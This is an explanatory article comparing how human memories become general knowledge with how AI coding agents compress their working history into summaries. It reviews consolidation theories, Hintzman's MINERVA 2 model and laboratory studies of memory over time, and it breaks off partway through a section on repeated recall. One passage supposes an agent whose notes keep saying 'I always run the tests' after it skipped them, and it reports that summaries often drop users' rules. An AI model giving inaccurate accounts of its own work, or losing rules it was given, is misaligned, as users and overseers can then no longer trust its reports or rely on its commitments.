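# How Episodes Become General Knowledge in Human Memory and in AI Agents' Summaries

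## Remembered events, general knowledge and agent summaries

People remember a few events in some detail for years, but most of what they live through fades into something more general. Someone who has eaten at the same café for ten years knows that the service is slow at noon, but can describe very few of the lunches where they noticed it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this change for decades. A change with a similar outcome now happens in AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a long task step by step. These agents build up more text than the model can read at once, so many replace the record of their work with a summary, which usually keeps the goal and the state of the work but leaves out many of the details.

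### Episodic and semantic memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event, with its time, place and circumstances. Semantic memory is general knowledge that doesn't include the event in which a person learned it. Renoult, Irish and colleagues give an example of each in their 2019 review, *From Knowing to Remembering*. Remembering that you read *1984* in Hyde Park yesterday is episodic, while knowing that George Orwell wrote it is semantic. Semantic memory also includes general facts about oneself. The review's example is "I have always been quite shy", which a person can believe without recalling any occasion when they were shy.

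Brain imaging shows that people use largely the same brain regions to recollect events and to draw on general knowledge. A notable exception is the hippocampus, which is part of the recollection network but not the general semantic network. Renoult and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of memory are closely intertwined but still distinct to some degree.

Three further terms, detail, gist and schema, are easiest to distinguish with an example. The details of a birthday party last Saturday might be that the wind kept blowing out the candles, the cake was lemon, and a boy called Sam cried when the magician chose another child. The gist is the central content of that one party without most of its details, such as that it was in the garden, a few things went wrong, and the children enjoyed it anyway. A schema is a knowledge structure that holds what many related events have in common, such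 as the presents, cake and singing at birthday parties generally. People often confuse gist and schema because both lack detail, but the gist is about last Saturday's party, and can be right or wrong about it, while the schema is about no particular party. Schemas also influence how people experience, store and retrieve new events, so a guest may well "remember" singing at a party where nobody sang.

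The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, binds the parts of an experience into a single memory. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has regions that handle perception, language and general knowledge. In the long-standing account that Renoult and colleagues review, the hippocampus stores a pattern that ties together some of the cortical activity an event produced. A cue, such as a song played at a party, can later revive that pattern and with it part of the original cortical activity. Theorists disagree about what happens to this arrangement as a memory ages. According to trace transformation theory, a gist-like version forms in the neocortex, while any detailed version that remains still depends on the hippocampus.

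### Why an agent's context fills up

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can read at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an application that accomplishes a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Those actions include reading files, running commands and searching the web.

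The model keeps no working record between calls. Each time, the agent must send it the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of the actions so far, so the input grows with every step. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows one session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with representative token counts. Instructions, notes and settings take up nearly 8,000 tokens before the user types anything. The user's request, to fix a login bug, adds only 45, a tiny part of what the model reads. Reading four files then adds 6,900 tokens, searching the code adds 600, and running the tests later adds 1,200.

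That illustration assumes a window of 200,000 tokens. Current Claude models have windows of a million, according to Anthropic's *context window* page for Claude Code, but a larger window only postpones the problem for an agent that works for days. Cutting the text down well before the window is full is also useful, because the quality of a model's reasoning falls as its input gets longer, an effect that engineers call context rot.

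### How compaction works

Compaction means replacing an agent's working history with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes.

1. The scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the model, counts the tokens in use and compares the count with a threshold somewhat below the size of the window.
2. When the count reaches the threshold, the scaffold sends the model the history together with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.
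3. The model writes the summary. The scaffold discards the old context and starts a new one, which contains the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. Work goes on from the summary, and new messages and results accumulate after it.
5. At the next threshold the model summarizes everything now in its context, including the first summary. For the early part of the task, the second summary has only the first one to go on.

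The prompt in the second step matters a good deal because it specifies what the model should keep. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) print one in full in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a study they ran with the open-source agent OpenCode. It covers what was done, what is under way, which files are changing, what comes next, user requests and constraints that should persist, and important technical decisions with the reasons behind them. Nearly all of this is meant to help with the rest of the task, and the prompt doesn't cover when something happened or how often.

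Claude Code's summaries follow a similar pattern. According to Anthropic, they keep the user's requests, files with important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks. They leave out full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can preserve more detail with an option, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, that keeps the most recent turns word for word and summarizes only the older ones.

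In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix an error in a Python file. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the context over the threshold. The model must then choose what to keep in the summary before anyone knows what the next question will be. If it keeps the patch but omits the test failures, the agent may never finish the repair, and if it omits the patch instead, the agent has no record that it had already settled on a fix.

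Deployed agents carry the last summary forward and build on it, mostly because writing a fresh one from the full history each time would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues work out an example with Claude Fable 5 and a history of 800,000 tokens. Writing one new summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do it again for every query.

The raw log, the unsummarized record of what the agent read, wrote and did, often still survives on disk. In the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, for example, compaction changes only the model's input, according to the institute's *Compaction* page. So a detail that an agent has "lost" may be gone from every record, or it may be in a file that the agent does not open.

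### Which agents do this, and when

According to Salle and colleagues, the widely used agents Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode mostly rely on some form of summarization, typically at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. The details vary between agents. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that in six of them a model condenses the conversation into a summary. For Codex, Vaughan (2026), in *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI*, reports a hard ceiling of 90 percent, which the developers added after too many compactions failed because the history no longer fitted.

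| Agent | What triggers compaction | What else is particular to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | A token threshold that users can lower, at most 90% of the window | Compacts before a user's turn or in the middle of one | Vaughan; Rombaut |
| Claude Code | Nearness to the limit; the exact point depends on model and settings | Re-reads up to five recently modified files afterwards | Anthropic |
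| Gemini CLI | A configurable percentage of the window | A further model call checks the summary for lost information | Tirmazi and colleagues; Rombaut |
| OpenCode | The conversation outgrows the usable window | First clears tool outputs older than the latest 40,000 tokens | Tirmazi and colleagues; Rombaut |
| OpenHands | The history passes a set limit, or the agent requests it | Keeps every original event in a permanent log | Rombaut |
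| Cline | The model decides, or a token threshold | Gives the model a "condense" tool | Rombaut |
| Aider | A token threshold | The summary overwrites the older messages | Rombaut |

The token threshold that triggers compaction determines how many times an agent's early history is compacted. When Salle and colleagues set the threshold at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history about 28 times per run on average, compared with less than once at 380,000 tokens.

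Some agents never summarize. SWE-agent, a research system, keeps the first and the most recent results and drops those in between, and the deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent crashes when its context window overflows. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish selection, which keeps some items of the history and deletes the rest, from generation, which can produce text that appears nowhere in the history. Deleting old messages may leave an agent with few episodes, but the remaining messages still record particular events. A general statement that nobody made at the time has to come from generation.

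### From three corrections to one preference

Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of how an agent's records of events can become general knowledge. A user corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The agent's memory may turn these three records into one: "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". In terms Du borrows from psychology, the dated corrections are episodic memory, the stated preference is semantic memory and the context window is working memory. Researchers call the rewriting consolidation, a term that in neuroscience means the change that makes a new memory last. Du writes that most current agents consolidate memories only when triggered by an explicit instruction or a rule of thumb.

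The new record is shorter and, for most purposes, more useful than the old ones. An agent that reads it will write the next date correctly without working through three old conversations. But it may lack a scope condition, meaning information about when a generalization does not apply. For example, all three corrections may have concerned invoices for a British client, while the same user wants American dates everywhere else. The record also lacks provenance, an account of which events or sources a stored claim came from. Without it, an agent can't tell whether the sentence came from three corrections over four weeks, which are decent evidence of a habit, or from one irritable remark, which would be poor evidence.

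An agent can arrive at general notes of this kind in two ways. The first is compaction, which works within a single task, so much of a first summary resembles gist because it is still about a particular bug and one afternoon's work. The second works across tasks. Claude Code loads a file of notes from earlier sessions, with build commands, patterns it noticed and mistakes to avoid. Codex CLI has a background process in which, in the version that Rombaut examined, one model extracts memories from recent sessions and a second merges them. The feature is off by default, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists settings for how many recent raw memories go into the merge (up to 256) and how long a memory can go unused before it is no longer eligible (30 days). Notes that draw on many sessions are closer to a schema than to gist. The two routes can overlap, because a long task may contain many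 similar episodes and its summary can generalize over all of them.

### Self-knowledge

The date-format note is about a user, but agents also store general statements about themselves, as people do, and these matter most for what follows. Self-knowledge here means true beliefs about one's own history, traits, abilities and commitments. History is what one has done and undergone. Traits are standing tendencies, such as a person's shyness or an agent's habit of testing code before handing it over. Abilities are what one can and cannot do. Commitments are what one has promised or accepted as binding, such as a user's instruction to leave a certain folder alone. Losing commitments is already a practical worry, since Salle and colleagues found that summaries often drop such rules.

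The definition does not assume consciousness. Tulving tied episodic memory closely to an awareness of oneself in time, the sense of living through an event again. Whether any AI system has something comparable is a separate question. An agent's belief can be a sentence in its notes, provided the agent relies on it when it answers or acts. To count as self-knowledge, the belief must be true. If an agent skipped the tests twice last week, "I always run the tests" is not self-knowledge, however often its summaries repeat it.

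This raises two questions. The first is whether compaction changes an agent's notes by the same process that transforms human memories, or only produces a similar result. If the processes differ, findings about people may be a poor guide to agents. The second is what self-knowledge loses when the episodes are gone. Someone who believes "I am careful" and can still recall a dozen occasions can check the belief against them, notice the exceptions and say when it began to be true. It is less clear what a person or an agent that has only the general belief can still do.

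## Theories of how an event becomes general knowledge

In 1900 the psychologists Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker reported that people who had just learned pairs of nonsense syllables easily forgot them if they were given other material immediately afterward. After about ten minutes, the pairs were much less vulnerable to new material, a change Müller and Pilzecker called consolidation. Doctors had already noticed a similar pattern over much longer periods in patients with brain damage, who often forgot the recent past but remembered their childhood.

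Neuroscientists now distinguish cellular consolidation, which strengthens the connections between nerve cells within minutes or hours, from systems consolidation, which can take years and changes which parts of the brain a memory depends on. *Systems consolidation, transformation and reorganization*, a handbook chapter by Moscovitch and Gilboa, reviews the theories of the slower process. Moscovitch helped devise two of them, so the chapter is partly a participant's history of a dispute. The theories differ over whether a person who recalls an old event still has the original memory, now held elsewhere in the brain, or a general version that has outlasted it.

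### Standard consolidation theory

Much of the standard theory goes back to the patient known as HM. After surgery on his medial temporal lobes, the region that contains the hippocampus, he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. He had also lost his memories of roughly the three years before the operation, while older memories seemed intact. Memories therefore seemed to depend on the hippocampus at first but not later.

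According to the theory, the hippocampus at first serves as an index to the neocortical parts of a memory. With time and repeated reactivation, the direct connections between those parts grow stronger, until any one part can activate the rest without the hippocampus. Consolidation is then complete, and the memory is stable.

None of these steps removes detail. Moscovitch and Gilboa list eleven premises behind the standard theory, some of them unstated, and one is that a memory keeps its episodic character. Someone who loses the hippocampus at sixty should therefore still be able to relive a wedding at twenty-five, including details such as the rain and the late taxi. Larry Squire and colleagues, who defended the theory for decades, wrote in 1984 that people forget some parts of a memory and absorb others into schemas before consolidation ends. Under the standard theory, then, memories of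 events can lose detail and contribute to general knowledge, but the move to the neocortex doesn't cause these changes.

Another premise of the standard theory is that memories of events and memories of facts consolidate in the same way. A strong reason to doubt this is that some people with hippocampal damage have lost detailed memories from several decades, occasionally from their whole lives, but kept much of their general knowledge. Defenders of the theory answer that such extensive losses occur only when the damage reaches beyond the hippocampus. They add that amnesic patients lose track of the stories they are telling and so seem to remember less than they do. Moscovitch and Gilboa reply that the same losses follow damage confined to the hippocampus, or even to one of its subfields. Patients do report more when interviewers ask specific questions, but so do healthy people, and the gap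 between them doesn't narrow.

### Multiple trace theory

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed multiple trace theory in 1997. They assumed that the hippocampus records whatever a person is conscious of, including a memory being recalled. Telling a friend about a wedding therefore leaves a new trace, which combines parts of the wedding with the kitchen where they talked. After thirty years of such conversations, the wedding has many traces spread through the hippocampus, while last week's dinner may have only one.

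Having more traces would explain why old memories tend to survive partial damage to the hippocampus, without any move to the neocortex. Suppose each trace independently has a 50% chance of surviving the damage. A memory with one trace is then lost half the time, while a memory with five traces is lost completely only once in 32 cases. Total damage destroys both. On this account, the detailed memory of an event always needs the hippocampus, however old the memory is.

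In this theory, general knowledge forms as the neocortex gradually extracts the regularities that related events share, perhaps helped by repeated recall. After thirty weddings, a guest knows how weddings go and no longer needs the hippocampus for that knowledge, but still needs it to remember any one wedding.

The reasoning about numbers of traces implies that larger hippocampal injuries should erase memories from further back in a person's past, but this prediction failed. The first test by Moscovitch and his colleagues found extensive memory loss regardless of how much of the hippocampus was damaged, and research on rodents found the same. Most attempts to show that old memories involve more hippocampal cells than new ones also failed. Moscovitch and Gilboa concede this. They also accept that the theory distinguished too sharply between episodic and semantic memory, and did little to explain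 how the memory of a single event, such as a wedding, changes over the years. They have kept its central claim, that detailed memories need the hippocampus for as long as they last.

### Trace transformation theory

Trace transformation theory adds an account of what the memory of one event can become. The garden birthday party with the lemon cake can illustrate the four versions of a memory that Moscovitch and Gilboa now distinguish.

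| Version | What it holds | Brain regions linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | The wind kept blowing out the candles and the cake was lemon | Back of the hippocampus, together with rear parts of the neocortex |
| Gist | The party was in the garden and a few things went wrong | Front of the hippocampus |
| Schema | Birthday parties have cake, singing and presents | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobes |
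| Meaning | A birthday party celebrates the date of someone's birth | Parts of the temporal and frontal lobes that handle concepts |

In this version of the theory, the gist of a particular party involves the hippocampus, and only the schema and the meaning don't. Simpler versions place gist in the neocortex. Moscovitch and Gilboa acknowledge that some brain-imaging studies fit the division between the front and back of the hippocampus and others don't.

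All four versions can form during the event and exist together afterwards. A guest asked about the party on the way home might describe the cake, or might say that it was like any other birthday party. The answer depends on what the question calls for as well as on the memory's age, so a general answer is weak evidence that the detail has been lost. The versions can also support one another, compete, or change into one another and back. In rats, for example, a reminder of the original place can restore a specific memory after the animals' behavior has become general.

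Most memories of events change over the years. Some keep only their gist, and some leave a schema with no trace of the event itself. Others stay detailed, although later experience may alter the details. The theory predicts that a memory depends on the hippocampus as long as it stays detailed, so only general memories can become independent of it.

This prediction can be tested only if researchers measure a memory's detail separately from whether it needs the hippocampus. In a 2021 study led by Adrian Gilmore, people in a scanner described events from the same day and from five to ten years earlier. The back of the hippocampus was less active for the old events, which the researchers took as support for the standard theory. Moscovitch and Gilboa point out that the old memories also contained fewer details, as their own theory predicts. Because memories usually lose detail as they age, old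 memories that are still vivid are a better test. Imaging studies overwhelmingly find the hippocampus active during these too. But activity doesn't prove that a memory needs the hippocampus, so the argument that it does still relies on studies of patients and animals with hippocampal damage.

The theory is much less specific about how transformation happens. Moscovitch and Gilboa list several possible mechanisms, including decay, interference from similar events, absorption into a schema and alteration during recall, but don't commit to any of them. Two memories could therefore have become general through quite different processes, which will also complicate the comparison with agents.

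### Rival accounts of old memories

Michael Yassa and Zachariah Reagh agree that each recall adds a trace, but they think the traces interfere with one another. The parts that overlap survive as general knowledge, while the details compete, and old memories gradually gain false details. Moscovitch and Gilboa object that people usually report fewer details about old events but still get most of what they report right. When people may leave out what they are unsure of, their accuracy is sometimes around 90 percent even after years.

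Daniel Barry and Eleanor Maguire argue that connections in the hippocampus are replaced too quickly to hold detail for years. In their theory, when people seem to relive a distant event, a schema in the prefrontal cortex guides the hippocampus as it builds a new scene, much as it would build an imaginary one. Damage to the hippocampus would then impair old memories because the brain can no longer build the scene. The theory explains findings from many of the same patients as trace transformation theory does, but if it is right, a vivid memory is not evidence that any of the original detail has survived.

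Moscovitch and Gilboa dispute this, citing research in which only about 15 percent of cells kept their place in a hippocampal map from day to day, while the network as a whole went on representing the surroundings for at least 30 days. Moscovitch also describes how security staff at a basketball arena wouldn't let him in with his yellow Swiss Army knife, so he hid it in the fender of a car on display in the lobby. His ten-year-old grandson was with him. At fourteen, the boy recalled the knife, its color and the car, and said he hadn't thought about the incident since. A schema of basketball games would not supply these details. This is a single anecdote, and it relies on the boy's word, but testing Barry and Maguire's proposal would take details like these, which are odd, correct and hard to guess.

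Robert Sutherland and Hugo Lehmann dispute trace transformation theory. They think repeated learning can strengthen memories outside the hippocampus until those memories, too, are specific to a time and place. Rats trained repeatedly before losing the hippocampus still showed more fear in the training box than in a new one. But the rats may have learned only the color and pattern of the walls, and Moscovitch and Gilboa consider the issue unresolved.

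Moscovitch and Gilboa think that only two of the eleven premises behind the standard theory clearly survive. These are that the hippocampus binds the parts of an experience together and that it serves as an index to them. They allow that connections within the neocortex may also strengthen with time. The term "systems consolidation" suggests a process that runs in one direction and then stops, but they think that memories keep changing for life and that schemas influence a memory before the event begins. In *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* (2022), they question whether the idea is still worth keeping, and in the handbook chapter they suggest replacing it with "a natural history of memory change".

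### Why the brain might keep a fast and a slow store

Complementary learning systems theory offers a reason for having two kinds of memory store. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) drew on the successes and failures of artificial neural networks. These networks store knowledge in the strengths of their connections, and the same connections serve many items. This sharing lets a network generalize, but it also means that learning a new item quickly can damage what the network already knew, a problem called catastrophic interference.

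It is hard for a single estimate to record one event and also preserve what was learned from earlier ones. Suppose a learner estimates that 95 percent of birthday parties have cake, then encounters a party without cake and moves its estimate some fraction of the way toward zero. If the fraction is 0.9, the estimate drops to 9.5 percent, which registers this party but erases nearly everything the learner knew about parties. If the fraction is 0.02, the estimate drops to 93.1 percent, which is a sensible revision but keeps almost no record of the party itself.

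With two memory stores, the brain can keep individual episodes and also generalize from them. The hippocampus records each episode quickly and later reinstates it in the neocortex, where connections change a little each time. In *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, McClelland and Goddard describe a replay of stored episodes that alternates with ongoing experience, so that the neocortex can generalize as it forms its own memories. The idea has roots in earlier work by the neuroscientist David Marr, as Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) note in an update of the theory.

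The neocortex mostly accumulates what the episodes have in common. Moscovitch and Gilboa conclude that individual episodes are effectively lost there, so the theory explains the growth of general knowledge better than it explains a detailed memory from forty years ago. It also implies that a brain has to keep its episodes for a while to generalize well. The neocortex learns from the recorded episodes repeatedly, whereas an agent's second summary is based only on the first.

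The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. Rats that already had a schema for where to find different foods learned new pairings of food and place that no longer needed the hippocampus after 48 hours. McClelland later showed that the theory can allow such fast learning in the neocortex when the new information fits what is already there. According to Moscovitch and Gilboa, events that clash with existing knowledge remain a problem for the theory, because people can remember them for a long time even though the neocortex may never fully absorb them.

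### When an event fits what a person already knows

People often have good memory both for things that fit their expectations and for surprises. In *How schema and novelty augment memory formation*, van Kesteren, Ruiter and colleagues (2012) tried to explain both with a model they named SLIMM, for "schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal regions".

The model centers on the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes, which detects how closely new information matches the knowledge active at the time. Van Kesteren and colleagues call this match resonance. If the match is good, the medial prefrontal cortex directly strengthens connections within the neocortex and inhibits the medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. If the information contradicts a strong expectation, the medial temporal lobe records the event along with its context.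 Information unrelated to anything the person knows benefits from neither process. Memory plotted against expectedness therefore forms a U, with the worst memory in the middle.

In one of their examples, a plastic duck in a bathroom is close to what people expect, while a cake is not. In an illustrative calculation with arbitrary units, the cake produces a prediction error of 1.6 and the duck 0.6. But the prospect of later recalling the object when thinking of the bathroom is 0.1 for the cake and 0.9 for the duck. Seeing the cake again might bring back the whole incident, but someone trying to remember what was in the bathroom could easily fail to recall the cake. A person may therefore have a good memory of an exception but not retrieve it with a general question.

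SLIMM predicts that when an event fits a schema, inhibition of the hippocampus weakens memory for details unrelated to the schema. Ordinary events would then lose much of their detail as they are stored, before any later forgetting. Surprising events would keep more detail, so the episodes a person still remembers would be a poor sample of what usually happens.

Raykov, Gurunandan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions and declarative memory encoding*, tested the model on 46 people in a brain scanner. The researchers included Richard Henson, one of the model's originators. In one task, people saw objects in expected or unexpected places, such as an alarm clock on a bedside shelf or on a pillow. In the other, they read familiar idioms with the usual ending or an odd one, such as "cook" instead of "hatch" in the saying about counting chickens. The answer choices in the memory tests were matched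 for how expected or how familiar they were, which made guessing from general knowledge less useful.

Both tasks produced the U-shaped pattern. But the scans didn't show the hippocampus supporting memory for unexpected items and the medial prefrontal cortex supporting memory for expected ones. The connection between the two regions also didn't vary with how expected an item was. The researchers had calculated that 34 people would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also tested memory within about two and a half hours, so the results don't show what happens over weeks.

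Other evidence counts against the inhibition that SLIMM predicts. Several studies that Moscovitch and Gilboa review found that the two regions worked together more closely when people learned information that fitted a schema. *To update or to create?* (2024), a review of novelty and prior knowledge, likewise attributes the quick absorption of such information to their interaction. The U-shaped pattern is better supported than the brain mechanism proposed to explain it.

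Relying on a schema can also lead to errors. In *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain*, van Kesteren and Meeter (2020) describe a misconception about photosynthesis. People enjoy sunlight but can survive without it, at least for a time, and a student may assume that the same is true of plants. The generalization is reasonable for people, but the student wrongly extends it to plants.

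### General knowledge without a general record

*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) showed that general knowledge may not need the lasting form of its own that all the theories so far give it. Hintzman's computer model, MINERVA 2, stores a separate trace of each experience and produces a generalization only when a question requires one.

Each trace is a list of features. A feature has the value 1 or -1, or 0 if it is unknown. The question, which Hintzman calls a probe, is a list of the same kind. The model answers in three steps:

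1. It compares the probe with every trace. For each trace it multiplies the matching features together, adds up the products, and divides by the number of features that are not zero in both lists. The result is the trace's similarity to the probe, at most 1.
2. It cubes the similarity to get the trace's activation. This greatly favors close matches. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become activations of 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.
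3. It multiplies every trace by its activation and adds the traces together, feature by feature. Hintzman calls the sum the echo.

Suppose the traces are of three birthday parties, each described by four features, where 1 means that the party had the feature and -1 that it didn't. The probe is (1, 1, 1, 1), a party with all four features.

| | Cake | Singing | Presents | Games | Similarity to probe | Activation |
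|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Party B | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Party C | 1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Echo | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | | |

Each party matches the probe on three features and differs on one, so its similarity is (3 - 1) / 4, or 0.5. Every number in the echo is positive, so the echo describes a party with cake, singing, presents and games, although no party in memory had all four. Cake has the largest value because all three parties had it.

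The previous probe already described the complete party, but a probe with only cake, (1, 0, 0, 0), shows that the echo doesn't merely repeat the probe. Each party now has a similarity of 0.25 and an activation of about 0.016, and the echo is roughly (0.047, 0.016, 0.016, 0.016). This echo is weaker than the previous one but has the same proportions, and its values for singing, presents and games can only have come from the traces.

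If the probe is Party A itself, (1, 1, 1, -1), its similarity to its own trace is 1. Parties B and C each match it on two features and differ on two, so their similarity is 0 and they add nothing to the echo. The echo is therefore (1, 1, 1, -1), identical to Party A, including the missing games. With real traces, the matches and differences would seldom cancel out exactly, so the other traces would usually blur the echo a little.

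The same store has returned both a typical party and a particular one, so abstraction doesn't logically require losing the episodes, even if human memory often does both. A store that held only the typical party would be worse in one respect, because it would describe a party that never took place and give no sign that each real party lacked something in that description.

Hintzman got similar results on a larger scale. He generated each category from a prototype, a central pattern of 13 features, and stored only examples that differed from it on four features. When he probed the model with the name of a category that had nine examples, the echo's correlation with the prototype averaged 0.79. In one run, the echo differed from the prototype in the sign of only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored example. Researchers have since used MINERVA 2 to study false memory,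 eyewitness identification and other topics, according to Crump Lab's *Instance theory and Minerva II*.

The model also casts doubt on a common argument for stored generalizations. In experiments with patterns of dots, people's ability to classify a prototype they had never seen declined more slowly than their ability to classify the examples they had studied. Many psychologists inferred that people store the prototype separately and forget it more slowly. But Hintzman found the same difference in his model after randomly erasing 75 percent of the features in its traces. The erasure affected studied examples more because classifying one depends heavily on its own trace, while classifying the prototype draws on all the traces. His simulated memories faded faster than people's, though the difference shrank when he stored six copies of each example.

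The party example shows how this can happen. If Party A's trace loses the information that there were no games, it becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). Probing with the original description of Party A then returns about (0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0), which leaves the games unknown. The probe for the complete party returns about (0.67, 0.42, 0.42, 0.25). This result is still positive throughout and is stronger than before, so losing the exception makes the generalization look better supported.

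The usual argument for separate stores is that patients with amnesia can lose episodes and keep general knowledge. Curtis (2017) answers it with a related single-store model that simulates amnesia by recording experiences less accurately. Inaccurate traces can still combine into a usable generalization when none of them is accurate enough to reproduce its own event.

The opposite pattern, in which people can remember events but have trouble with general knowledge, is harder to explain with one store. Moscovitch and Gilboa describe patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex who had trouble with scripts for everyday activities, such as eating at a restaurant. In another study, patients with damage in this region could describe a moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people, once a cue had helped them find the memory. If general knowledge came straight from the traces,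 people with good traces should have it. The damage may instead affect how the brain searches and combines traces, but a single-store theory would then need mechanisms that MINERVA 2 lacks.

Hintzman allows that people also store generalizations. Someone who reflects on an echo and thinks "I'm always late for parties" has had another experience, and the model would store a trace of the moment they drew that conclusion, alongside the traces of the parties.

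Keeping every trace takes a lot of storage and computation. Storing the three parties takes 12 numbers, where a single prototype would take four, and the difference grows with each new party. The model must also compare every probe with every trace. With a million traces of a thousand features each, one probe would require about a billion multiplications to find the similarities and another billion to form the echo. Hintzman assumes that all the traces respond at once, which saves time but requires a way to activate each of them.

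More traces can also cause more interference. When Hintzman had the model recall the name of a category, the other items in memory blurred the first echo. He could clean up the echo by using it as a new probe, and three or four rounds were usually enough. The result was usually a virtually perfect copy of the right name, but sometimes a perfect copy of a wrong one.

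## Laboratory experiments on the effects of time and existing schemas

A person who remembers only the gist of a picture can still pass an ordinary memory test. Someone who saw a green tractor needs to remember only that it was a tractor to recognize the picture later and to reject a picture of skyscrapers. Rejecting a picture of a red tractor requires remembering more detail. Psychologists call a similar new picture like this a lure. They count how often people mistake lures for pictures they saw, after different delays, to estimate how much detail people have forgotten.

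### Accepting a similar picture as the original

Dandolo and Schwabe (2018), in *Time-dependent memory transformation along the hippocampal anterior–posterior axis*, showed 48 people 60 pictures of scenes and objects, half of them neutral and half unpleasant. One group of 24 came back after a day and the other after 28 days. They judged whether they had seen each picture before while their brains were scanned. The test included the original pictures, completely new ones, and lures that had the same general content as the originals but different details.

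After 28 days, people still recognized about 75 percent of the originals. They wrongly accepted almost 25 percent of the lures, but only 5 percent of the completely new pictures. A general readiness to answer "old" would not explain this difference, because it should have led people to accept many more of the completely new pictures too.

Dandolo and Schwabe also compared each person's responses to an original and its own lure. They counted a memory as detailed if the person accepted only the original, as transformed if the person accepted both, and as forgotten if the person accepted neither. The 28-day group had fewer detailed memories than the one-day group and more transformed and forgotten ones. After a month, people had therefore forgotten some pictures and remembered others in a more general form.

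A red tractor looks like a green one and also belongs to the same category, so these lures can't show which kind of similarity misled people. Krenz, Alink and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature*. They showed 60 pictures to 52 young adults and tested their memory after one day or 28 days. Each original picture had one lure that resembled it in meaning and another that resembled it in appearance. In their published example, the original shows a bicycle-sharing station, the lure similar in meaning shows bicycles at a different station, and the lure similar in appearance shows bottled water in a supermarket.

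People recognized 92 percent of the originals after a day and 76 percent after 28 days. They also became much more likely to accept lures that were similar in meaning. At 28 days, these lures made up 53 percent of the new pictures that people wrongly accepted, while lures similar in appearance made up 23 percent and unrelated pictures 24 percent. The pattern held when Krenz and colleagues gave more weight to confident errors, so it was not due only to hesitant guesses.

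If memories had only lost visual detail, people should also have become more likely to accept lures that looked similar, such as the bottled water. Krenz and colleagues conclude that the change is semantic, and they report no credible evidence of a perceptual change. The second conclusion is less secure than the first because people accepted the visually similar lures no more often than unrelated pictures at either delay. These lures may have been too easy to reject to reveal a fading visual memory.

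In both experiments, people forgot fewer of the unpleasant pictures over the 28 days but were also more likely to accept lures similar to them. An upsetting event may therefore be more likely than a neutral one both to stay in memory and to do so in a general form. Lars Schwabe worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. Both studies tested different people at the two delays, so the change over time is inferred from group averages.

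### Activity in the hippocampus

In Dandolo and Schwabe's scans, the front of the hippocampus was less active in the 28-day group than in the one-day group, while activity at the back didn't differ significantly. People with more activity at the front when they saw a lure were less likely to accept it. The correlation was -0.60 across all 48 people, but part of that came from the difference between the two groups. It was -0.45 in the one-day group and -0.37 in the 28-day group, where it was not statistically significant.

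The front of the hippocampus was also less active for new pictures, which nobody could have remembered. Dandolo and Schwabe reply that people need specific memories to reject new pictures as well as to accept old ones. This is convincing for a picture of a red tractor, but people can reject a picture of skyscrapers just by remembering that they saw tractors and footbridges.

The researchers therefore examined the pattern of activity as well as its overall level. A scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, and the measurements for one picture form a pattern. Correlating the patterns for two pictures shows how similarly a region responds to them. The patterns for different pictures were most distinct at the front of the hippocampus and most alike at the back. The patterns at the back were also more gist-like after 28 days.

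Krenz and colleagues found much the same. Distinct activity patterns at the front of the hippocampus declined with time. The back increasingly repeated the pattern it had shown when the person first saw the picture, and this repetition was associated with the picture's general meaning. Regions of the prefrontal and parietal cortex also came to respond more according to meaning. These results are consistent with the claim in trace transformation theory that gist-like versions of memories form in the neocortex. But they reverse the division Moscovitch and Gilboa propose within the hippocampus, in which the back represents detail and the front represents gist.

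### The effect of repeated recall

People also think and talk about their memories as time passes. Lifanov, Linde-Domingo and Wimber (2021), in *Feature-specific reaction times reveal a semanticisation of memories over time*, tested whether recalling something speeds the shift toward meaning. Participants learned to associate verbs with pictures of objects, then saw each verb and answered questions about its picture as fast as they could. Neuroscience News' *Memory Details Fade Over Time, With Only the Main Gist Preserved* gives as examples a question about appearance, whether the picture was in color or grayscale, and one about meaning, whether the object was animate.

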